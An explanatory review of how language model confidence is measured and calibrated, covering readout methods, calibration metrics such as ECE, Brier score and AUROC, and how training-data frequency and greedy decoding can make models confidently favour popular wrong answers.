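# Calibration of language model confidence and the influence of training data frequency

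## Confidence, calibration and frequency in training data

A large language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, but its users often want to know how likely its answer is to be correct. A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct, whichever method is used to obtain it. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident on a set of answers when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy on that set. Both its answers and its confidence appear to depend on how often names and facts occur in its training data.

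Suppose a model is asked who directed an obscure film, and it names a director far better known than the real one, giving that answer a probability of 90%. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes errors of this kind. The famous name occurs often in training text, and that frequency could have led the model to choose the name, to be confident in it, or both.

Fame can change the model's answer and its confidence separately. Suppose that, without the influence of fame, the model would give the right director 30% and the famous one 20%. If fame raises the famous name to 35%, the answer changes but confidence stays low. If the famous name would have led anyway at 40%, and fame raises it to 90%, confidence rises but the answer stays the same. The high confidence of popular wrong answers does not distinguish these cases, and Ni and colleagues state that their findings are correlational.

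### How a model produces an answer

A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

If a director's name takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and then 0.9, the name as a whole has probability 0.54.

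A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Sampling at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the probabilities unaltered, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. If the famous director has a probability of 40% and the right one 30%, sampling produces the right name in about three tries out of ten, while greedy decoding never does. So if frequency in the training data gives the wrong name even a small lead, greedy decoding will always produce it.

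A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a large text corpus, by adjusting it to make that text as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

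Post-training is all the training that turns the first sort of model into the second. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as applying the same next-token objective to pairs of prompts and responses. Preference optimisation uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the chosen and rejected answers. Both methods use a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, which is a copy saved at the start of this stage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

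A single model can go through all of these stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, then turned it into a reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They also released a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR, which lets researchers study RLVR without the effects of SFT and DPO.

The change of objective from one training stage to the next matters for confidence. Pretraining and SFT fit a distribution over text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that rewards instead attach to single outputs. A model would maximize its reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring response, but the penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps it from doing so. This kind of reward gives the model no incentive to get the probabilities of the other responses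 right.

### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard illustration of calibration, a weather forecaster. He is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days he gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for his other forecast probabilities. A plot of the observed frequencies against the forecast probabilities then falls on the diagonal.

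Calibration is defined for collections of forecasts, so one misnamed director cannot show that a model is overconfident, just as one wet day cannot show that a 30% forecast of rain was wrong. The model's 90% confidence in the film example would be consistent with good calibration if nine in ten of its other answers at that confidence were right.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day is calibrated, though such forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. He accordingly reported calibration as a "minimal desirable property" of forecasts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a language model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate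 which answers to check. Calibration doesn't require accuracy either, since a model that is right 20% of the time and attaches 20% confidence to every answer is just as well calibrated.

The constant forecaster cannot tell one case from another. The usual measure of this ability in models is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 60% before every dry one separates the days perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it never rains on his 60% days.

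Meteorologists call these properties reliability and resolution and treat them as independent. Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. For example, if a forecaster's "60%" means a dry day, the forecasts become excellent once a listener learns this. No such correction can improve the forecasts of someone who always gives the yearly average.

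Language models show the same split. Across six models and three sets of factual questions, Ni and colleagues measured a very poor expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.356 and a fairly good AUROC of 0.839. Rescaling the token probabilities with a single fitted number cut the calibration error to 0.204 and did not change the AUROC.

How well rescaling works therefore depends on how frequency affects confidence. If frequent names raised confidence on right and wrong answers alike, rescaling would largely correct the miscalibration. If they raise it mainly on answers that are popular and wrong, rescaling can match average confidence to average accuracy, but the popular errors will still rank among the correct answers in confidence.

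### Three kinds of frequency

"Frequency in the training data" can mean several things, and the literature often merges them.

The simplest kind of frequency is string frequency, the number of times a word or other sequence of characters occurs. Common first names and surnames have a high string frequency, regardless of whom they refer to. The frequency of an entity is the number of times text refers to one particular person, film or city under any name. Researchers usually use the term "popularity" for a proxy for this number. The frequency of a fact is harder to count because a fact can be worded in many ways. Most studies instead use a co-occurrence count, the number of documents in which the entity asked about and the answer both appear.

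These biases can lead to different mistakes about the same film. A bias towards frequent entities favours a famous director with no connection to the film. A bias towards co-occurrence favours someone who appears on the same pages as the film, and Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names the film's producer. A bias towards frequent strings could favour a common first name and the surname that usually follows it.

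A co-occurrence count doesn't record how two entities are related. A page that mentions a film and its producer adds to the count for that pair even if it doesn't say that the producer directed the film. The significance of a count also depends on how much has been written about the film. Five shared documents are a large share of what exists on an obscure film but a tiny share for a blockbuster. Ni and colleagues found that, among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models answered more accurately when the count was large relative to the popularity of the entity in the question.

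Few researchers can measure these frequencies in the text a model was trained on. Developers of the leading closed models keep their corpora private, and Ettinger and colleagues observe that most RLVR research builds on open-weight models whose pretraining data is also undisclosed. Researchers therefore turn to Wikipedia. Ni and colleagues measure an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it (its sitelinks), and they count co-occurrence in Wikipedia documents.

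The proxies are reasonable but coarse. In questions about the birthplaces of basketball players, the median player shared three Wikipedia documents with his birthplace when ChatGPT answered correctly, and one when it answered wrongly. A difference of two documents is a weak basis for estimating exposure across trillions of tokens. Ambiguous names also distort the counts, because a search for a name can match mentions of other things that share it. For this reason, Ni and colleagues discarded questions about films and songs that involved names with more than 6,000 occurrences.

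Even a perfect count of web pages would not show how often each document appears in a model's training data, because developers remove duplicates and repeat the documents they think are good. Ettinger and colleagues did both for Olmo 3, but they published the resulting mix, so anyone can count what that model was trained on. Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 are other fully open model families. For the most widely used models, public figures are missing on both training data and confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

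### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

A language model can be calibrated to text or to truth. It is calibrated to text if the continuations it assigns a 30% probability come next about 30% of the time in fresh text of the same kind. It is calibrated to truth if about 30% of the answers it assigns a 30% probability are correct. Pretraining optimizes for calibration to text, but users care about calibration to truth.

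Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens but write mostly gibberish. Modern models write fluently, but predicting text well still does not ensure accurate information about the world. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is an excellent prediction after "tuna", but nearly every sentence of this sort would be false if a model made it up.

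Text also differs from reality in systematic ways. People seldom state the obvious, which linguists call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely call a banana yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM and GPT-3 on typical colours and concluded that very large models can overcome certain reporting biases that arise from words occurring near each other. But other discrepancies come from what people believe. If a tenth of the population held that the Earth is flat and wrote accordingly, a model calibrated to their text would assign that answer a probability of 10%.

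The same analysis applies to the obscure film. Suppose a model has retained nothing about it and falls back on how often each name follows the words "directed by". The famous director made one film in 500 but accounts for one in 20 of these mentions, because people write so much about his work. If the model gives his name a probability of 5%, it is calibrated to text. On a quiz that draws films at random, that probability is 25 times too high, because his share of mentions is 25 times his share of films. If the model gave his name 0.2% instead, it would be calibrated to truth, even though it chose the name by frequency and the answer is almost always wrong. Guessing a popular name is therefore a calibration failure only when the model gives the guess the wrong probability.

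The two kinds of calibration can also coincide. If the text that follows a type of question consists mostly of correct answers, a model that predicts the text well will give correct answers the right probability. Differences in wording complicate this, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, dealt with this by sampling many responses at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. They found that base models were well calibrated on question-answering datasets when the models answered in a word or a sentence. Their theory requires the test questions to resemble a sizeable part of the pretraining text, so the finding doesn't justify assuming good calibration on subjects where that text is sparse or skewed.

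Wagner and Abend also argue that a model trained to respond can have a sensible response distribution that does not match the chances of the outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wants to call the next toss correctly as often as possible should call heads every time. A model that has learned to give the best answer should likewise put nearly all its probability on "heads", even though the chance of heads is still 60%. On their view, researchers who compare such probabilities with accuracy and report overconfidence are making a category error, and should ask the model to write out a probability instead.

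The argument explains why answer probabilities might become concentrated during post-training. It is less persuasive as a reason to stop measuring them, because anyone who reads 90% as the chance of being right will be misled regardless of the training objective. The argument also adds a possible explanation for the misnamed director, in which frequency put the famous name slightly ahead in the base model and later training to commit to the best guess raised its probability to 90%.

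## How confidence is read from a model and calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers need to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks already supply both, except for open-ended writing. Researchers can compute confidence from token probabilities, have the model judge its own answer, count how often repeated answers agree, or ask the model to write down a percentage. These methods can give different confidences for the same answer. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared token probabilities with the certainty that four models expressed in words. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between the two was never above 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement.

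### Answer probability

The most direct readout multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It costs almost nothing, because the model computes these numbers anyway as it generates the answer. But every extra token lowers the product, so long answers look less certain than short ones. A common correction takes the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens:

length-normalised probability = P(answer | question)^(1/T)

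A model's confidence in an answer can be measured as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If a director's name has two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, their product is 0.54 and their geometric mean is 0.73.

The length-normalised figure is not the probability of any event. Suppose a model answers in a six-token sentence, with a probability of 0.99 for each of five predictable tokens and 0.3 for the director's name. The product is 0.29, close to the chance that the model names this director. The length-normalised figure is 0.81, because the predictable tokens raise the mean. A value of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in different styles of answer. When Ni and colleagues used this measure in their 2024 paper to sort answers into confident and unconfident, the best cut-off varied significantly between datasets, and they needed labelled questions from each dataset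 to find it.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of length. The prompt lists the options under letters, and the researcher reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, usually rescaled to add up to 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the measured confidence still depends on choices such as whether to count a letter with a space in front of it.

A model may also favour a letter or a position in the list, regardless of which option is there. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a subject and always puts 40% on "A". If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, its confidence is 0.4 and its accuracy is 0.25. Researchers can correct this by rotating the options through all four positions and averaging each option's probability, which lowers this model's confidence to 0.25 but takes four times as much computation. Multiple choice also limits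 the study of frequency effects, because a model can only favour a famous wrong name if it is one of the options.

### One answer in many wordings

Different wordings of the same answer split its probability, and length normalisation doesn't solve this. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, two longer wordings of that answer a combined 0.5, and "Lyon" 0.1, the total probability for Paris is 0.9, but the most probable response has a probability of only 0.4. A researcher who used the probability of the most probable response as the measure of confidence would find the model badly underconfident on a set of such questions.

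The split can even change which answer seems to lead. If the right answer has 60% spread evenly over three wordings, and a wrong answer has 40% in one wording, the most probable single response is wrong. The quantity of interest is the sum over all responses with the same meaning:

P(meaning k | question) = Σ P(z | question), over all responses z that mean k

Nobody can list all these responses, so researchers have to estimate the sum.

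The problem can also distort comparisons between famous and obscure people, because some people go by more names than others. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bill Gates, who is also William Henry Gates III. If famous people tend to go by more names, the probability of a single string will understate the model's confidence in answers that name them.

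### The probability of "True"

Confidence can also be read from the probability of a single token. After the model answers the question, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true. The probability of "True" serves as the confidence. The wording of the answer no longer matters much, but the method requires a second call to the model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied this method to models whose token probabilities were unavailable, by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model replied "True".

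The measured confidence can depend on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's. The model is also judging its own answer, so whatever led it to choose a famous name may also lead it to judge that name correct.

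How well the method works varies by model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the second call returns a written probability. On 99 trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash gave its answers an average probability of 77.6% but got 90.9% of them right. For Claude Sonnet 5, this version separated right from wrong answers better than any other method tested, with an AUROC of 0.959. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so small differences between methods mean little.

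### Semantic confidence

Semantic confidence uses sampling to estimate the total probability of all the wordings of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1. For factual questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model is counted as correct if that group's answer matches the reference answer. A lower temperature would concentrate the samples on the leading answer and inflate its share.

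The method takes a lot of compute, with 50 generations per question plus the grouping, but using fewer samples makes a model look more confident than it is. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, each with a true share of 0.5. The more frequent answer will have an average share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50. This bias may be small compared with other errors. Tian and colleagues, who used ten samples, found no meaningful improvement in ChatGPT's calibration when they took 20.

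Agreement between samples shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but a model can consistently repeat a mistake. Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. If a model gives a famous name because that name is frequent in its training data, more samples will produce the same name.

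### Stated confidence

The easiest way for a user to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes its confidence as a number or in words, which takes a few extra tokens and works through any text interface. Tian and colleagues tested several forms of the request. In one, the model gives an answer and a probability together. In another, it lists up to four guesses with a probability for each, and the researcher keeps the guess with the highest probability. In a third, the model gives the probability in a separate turn. The model can also choose a phrase such as "Likely", which the researchers converted to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the measured accuracy of answers with that phrase. Asking for several guesses can change the final answer as well as its confidence, so a comparison between prompts should also report accuracy.

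Small changes in the wording of the request also change the confidence score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in two equivalent ways, once as the chance that the answer was right and once as the chance that it was wrong. The scores shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### Readouts on current closed models

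Answer probability is largely unavailable on the leading closed models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token log probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities among the fields that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, LossFunctionary reported that an older interface returned Gemini's log probabilities but the newer one did not. Someone replied that this was intended.

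The other readouts still work. Stated confidence needs only text. Semantic confidence needs many separate calls on Anthropic's interface, which returns one response at a time. That interface also rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, but semantic confidence needs a temperature of 1 anyway. OpenAI's reasoning models allow only the default temperature. A model can judge its own answer by writing a number or by replying "True" or "False" repeatedly.

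Token probabilities would be of limited use for a model that reasons before answering, even if they were public. The reasoning has usually settled on a name by the time the model writes its final answer, so the name's tokens may have a probability near 1 even though another run might produce a different name. Repeated sampling captures that variation if each sample includes the reasoning from the start.

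### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Once each answer has a confidence and has been graded, the usual first step is to draw a reliability diagram. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the practice to a 1920 table of rain forecasts.

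Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, over all bins m

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Take a model that answers 100 questions, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.5:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
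|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The reader can't tell from this number whether the model is overconfident or underconfident without comparing its average confidence, 0.74, with its accuracy, 0.65. ECE values from different papers may not be comparable, because definitions vary. Tian and colleagues, for instance, describe their gaps as squared.

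The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers a confidence of 0.501 and 50 wrong answers 0.499. With five bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, and the ECE is 0. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.499. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an alternative in which every bin holds the same number of answers. This helps when most confidences are near 1 and the other bins would be almost empty, but the ECE can still jump when a confidence crosses a boundary. ECE is nonetheless by far the most common calibration measure, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024).

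Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. For each answer, Błasiok and Nakkiran take the difference between the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the confidence p. They spread this difference over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped weight K of width σ, then add up the absolute size of what remains:

smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K_σ(t, p_i) × (y_i − p_i)| dt

In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, the positive and negative differences are so close together that they nearly cancel, and the smoothed error is about 0.02. Reflecting the weights at 0 and 1 keeps them within that range.

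As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, the method chooses the width σ that equals the resulting error, so σ is not an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. A simple search can find this width because the error falls as σ grows. On one dataset, Błasiok and Nakkiran obtained errors of 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing.

### The Brier score, log loss and AUROC

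ECE doesn't reward a model for telling right answers from wrong ones, so researchers report other scores beside it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The 100 answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.226. The score splits into parts that correspond to calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = Σ (n_m / N)(confidence_m − accuracy_m)² − Σ (n_m / N)(accuracy_m − A)² + A(1 − A)

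A is the accuracy on all questions. The first term is the calibration error, here 0.0135. The second improves the model's score when the model sorts its answers into groups with different accuracies, and is 0.015 here. The third depends only on A and equals 0.2275. The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but assigns each a confidence of 0.65. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.2275 is slightly worse than the first model's 0.226.

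Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be the case:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Log loss ranks these two models in the opposite order, with 0.670 for the first and 0.647 for the second, because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. Both scores are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss becomes infinite when a wrong answer has a confidence of exactly 1, which happens when a model states 100% confidence in a mistake or all its samples agree on one. Researchers who use log loss with those readouts have to cap the confidence below 1, and the result then depends on the cap.

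AUROC measures discrimination alone:

AUROC = P(confidence of a random right answer > confidence of a random wrong answer)

Ties count as half. The first model scores 0.63 and the second 0.5. The "AUC" in the tables of Tian and colleagues is the area under a different curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions answered as the model drops its least confident answers.

### Calibration within frequency groups

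All of these scores can hide an effect of frequency if researchers compute them only for the whole test. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about rare facts and 50 about common ones, all at a confidence of 0.7. It gets 50% of the rare questions right and 90% of the common ones. Overall accuracy is 70% and ECE is 0, yet the model is overconfident by 0.2 on rare facts and underconfident by 0.2 on common ones. AUROC is 0.5, which shows that confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that frequency would.

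The remedy is to measure calibration separately within each frequency group. Detommaso and colleagues apply a general form of this requirement, called multicalibration, to language models. Their motivating case resembles the one above: a perfectly calibrated model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. For a group g, they define the group calibration error as

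gASCE(g) = average of (accuracy − p)² over the confidence levels p in group g

where accuracy refers to the answers in the group that have confidence p. A model is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if this error is below α divided by the group's share of all cases, for every group on a chosen list. In the example each group has an error of 0.04. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as both "about a rare entity" and "about film". The same definition appears in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), with medical questions as an example of a group.

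Grouping questions by the popularity of the entity in the question shows whether the model is overconfident about obscure subjects. To see whether famous answers receive too much confidence, researchers have to group by the popularity of the answer the model gave. Those groups change when the model's answers change. If post-training leads a model to name famous directors more often, the "famous answer" group will contain different questions before and after, so any difference in calibration may come partly from the change in questions.

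Grouping questions by the popularity of the correct answer doesn't solve this problem, because it would make even an ideal forecaster seem miscalibrated. On days when it did rain, every 30% forecast of rain was too low, however good the forecaster. Similarly, a model that sensibly gives a famous director a small chance of having made a film will look underconfident on the films he did make. Detommaso and colleagues avoid this by defining their groups over questions and the model's answers, so the groups can't depend on the correct answer. For the same reason, a calibration test can use counts of how often the film appears with the name the model gave, but not with the correct name.

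Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how far repeated answers agreed. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but calibration was better for people with more Wikipedia pages linking to them. Across three kinds of question, answers about popular entities tended to lie above the overall curve and answers about obscure ones below it, which means the model was more overconfident about obscure entities. The differences between nationalities were larger, with satisfactory calibration for American and French people and very poor calibration for Indian and Chinese people. Nationality and popularity on Wikipedia are probably correlated, so the two sets of differences may partly have the same cause.

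Chen and colleagues measure such differences with a version of the Brier score that splits into calibration loss, grouping loss and a part that no forecaster could remove. Grouping loss is the average squared distance between the true chance of being right on a question and the average chance for all questions given the same confidence. In the example with 50 rare and 50 common facts, grouping loss is at least 0.04, while calibration loss is 0. In their experiments, ordinary recalibration lowered grouping loss in some cases and raised it in others. On questions about who composed a song, recalibration cut LLaMA-7B's calibration loss from 0.256 to 0.002, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. Recalibrating eight groups of questions separately reduced the grouping loss to 0.009. A decision tree formed the groups using the model's internal representation of each question,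 so these figures don't isolate the effect of frequency.

A comparison of calibration between common and rare facts has to allow for the difference in accuracy. In a 2024 paper, Ni and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the parents of celebrities, and then gave the parents' names and asked for a child, which is a less common kind of question. They counted how often ChatGPT was either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. When confidence was read from token probability, this share was 0.77 on the common questions and 0.88 on the uncommon ones. They concluded that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better on less common questions, which appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding. But ChatGPT got only 13% of the uncommon questions right, so a model that was never confident would have scored 0.87 on them. On the common questions, a model that was always confident or never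 confident would have scored at most 0.58. ChatGPT therefore beat these baselines by 0.19 on the common questions and by 0.01 on the uncommon ones, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding.

### Small samples, wrong labels and automatic graders

Dividing a test into frequency groups leaves fewer answers in each, and noise inflates ECE because every gap between confidence and accuracy counts as positive. A perfectly calibrated model with ten answers at a confidence of 0.7 will show an average gap of 0.11 by chance, compared with about 0.04 for 100 answers. If a test contains fewer rare facts than common ones, the rare group will tend to look worse calibrated for this reason alone. Researchers can compare groups of equal size, or resample the questions many times to see how much the result varies. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) supports another approach, which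 averages calibration errors over similar inputs instead of estimating them one input at a time. Applied to frequency, this would mean smoothing the error along a popularity scale, without a sharp line between rare and common facts.

Mistakes in the benchmark also look like miscalibration. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their scoring had marked wrong. It had rejected "Hazell" where the reference was "James Hazell", and one reference credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when the model's answer of eight was correct. After the corrections, and the removal of one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Claude's from 88% to 91.9%. Each corrected answer had counted as a possible case of overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues didn't check the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among them remain. Such mistakes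 are a danger for frequency studies because they may be more common for obscure facts, which fewer people have checked.

Many studies now use a language model as the grader, because exact matching rejects too many valid wordings. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. Chen and colleagues used a smaller model trained to recognize when one sentence implies another, and found no mistakes in 50 grades they checked by hand. Graders do worse when they have to find the evidence in a long text. Meyer and colleagues had Claude compare DeepSeek's biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts.

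Refusals can also distort measured calibration, because questions the model doesn't answer drop out of the calculation. Mixtral declined to give birth dates in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues left two open models out of their 2024 comparison of common and uncommon questions because the models often refused questions containing names. If a model refuses mainly when the person is obscure, the rare questions that remain will be the easiest for it, and its calibration on rare facts will look better than it is.

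## How next-token training turns text frequencies into probabilities

Pretraining uses the log loss to score the model on the probability it gave to each next token in the text. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of these scores, called the cross-entropy loss. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

### Why the loss is lowest at the text's own frequencies

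Take the opening of a sentence that occurs ten times in the training data, seven times followed by A and three times by B. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss over the ten occurrences is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss is 0.611 there, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.765 at p = 0.9. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, because each of the three occurrences of B adds a larger and larger loss.

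The same holds for any number of continuations. If q is the frequency of each continuation in the text and p is the model's probability for it, then

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The expected next-token loss is H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where q is the distribution of the training text and p is the model's distribution. H(q) is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this identity to argue that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) promote calibration, provided that the training data represent the task.

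The identity also suggests a rough check on real models. If a model matches the text, its expected loss, calculated from its own probabilities, should equal its actual loss on average. In the example, the expected and actual losses are both 0.611 when the model has p = 0.7, but they are 0.325 and 0.765 when it has p = 0.9. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) made this comparison on real text and found that Qwen3's expected loss was systematically lower than its actual loss. Equal averages would not prove that a model matches the text, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

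Pretraining raises the probability of a frequent continuation only until it matches how often that continuation occurs in the text. Suppose a context is followed by A seven times out of ten and by B the other three, and the model gives A probability p. A training step raises A's raw score by an amount proportional to 1 − p when A follows, and lowers it by an amount proportional to p when B follows. At p = 0.5, the seven increases total 3.5 and the three decreases total 1.5, so A's probability rises. At p = 0.7, both total 2.1, so it stays the same. At p = 0.9, the increases total 0.7 and the decreases total 2.7, so A's probability falls even though A is still the more frequent continuation.

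### How decoding turns a majority into a fixed answer

Greedy decoding always picks the leading token, so a model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 produces A every time.

Lower temperatures have a milder form of the same effect. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

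Lowering the temperature during decoding raises A's share from the 70% learned in training to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and almost 99% at 0.2. As the temperature approaches 0, the formula turns into greedy decoding.

When a model's probabilities match the truth, choosing the most probable answer gives the best chance of being right, just as always calling heads is the best way to guess a coin biased toward heads. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time and sampling is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In longer texts, an improbable token can throw off everything that follows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes lowering the temperature and removing improbable tokens as standard methods that improve quality but reduce diversity.

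Greedy decoding can favour a common string over the most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a model gives Maria Rossi a probability of 40%, John Smith 25%, John Brown 20% and various others the rest. "John" is the most probable first token, at 45%, and "Smith" is the most probable token after it. The model therefore outputs John Smith, although it gave Maria Rossi a higher probability.

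None of this changes the probabilities that training produced. A researcher who reads the probability of A before any temperature adjustment still gets 0.7. But a user who asks the question ten times at a low temperature will probably see A ten times, and may conclude that the model is certain.

### When the frequent continuation is false

The derivation doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If A is a widely repeated error and B is the correct answer, the loss is still lowest when the model assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The model is then calibrated to text but 70% confident in an error, and greedy decoding will produce that error every time. One such case is compatible with calibration to truth, but the model would be badly overconfident on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

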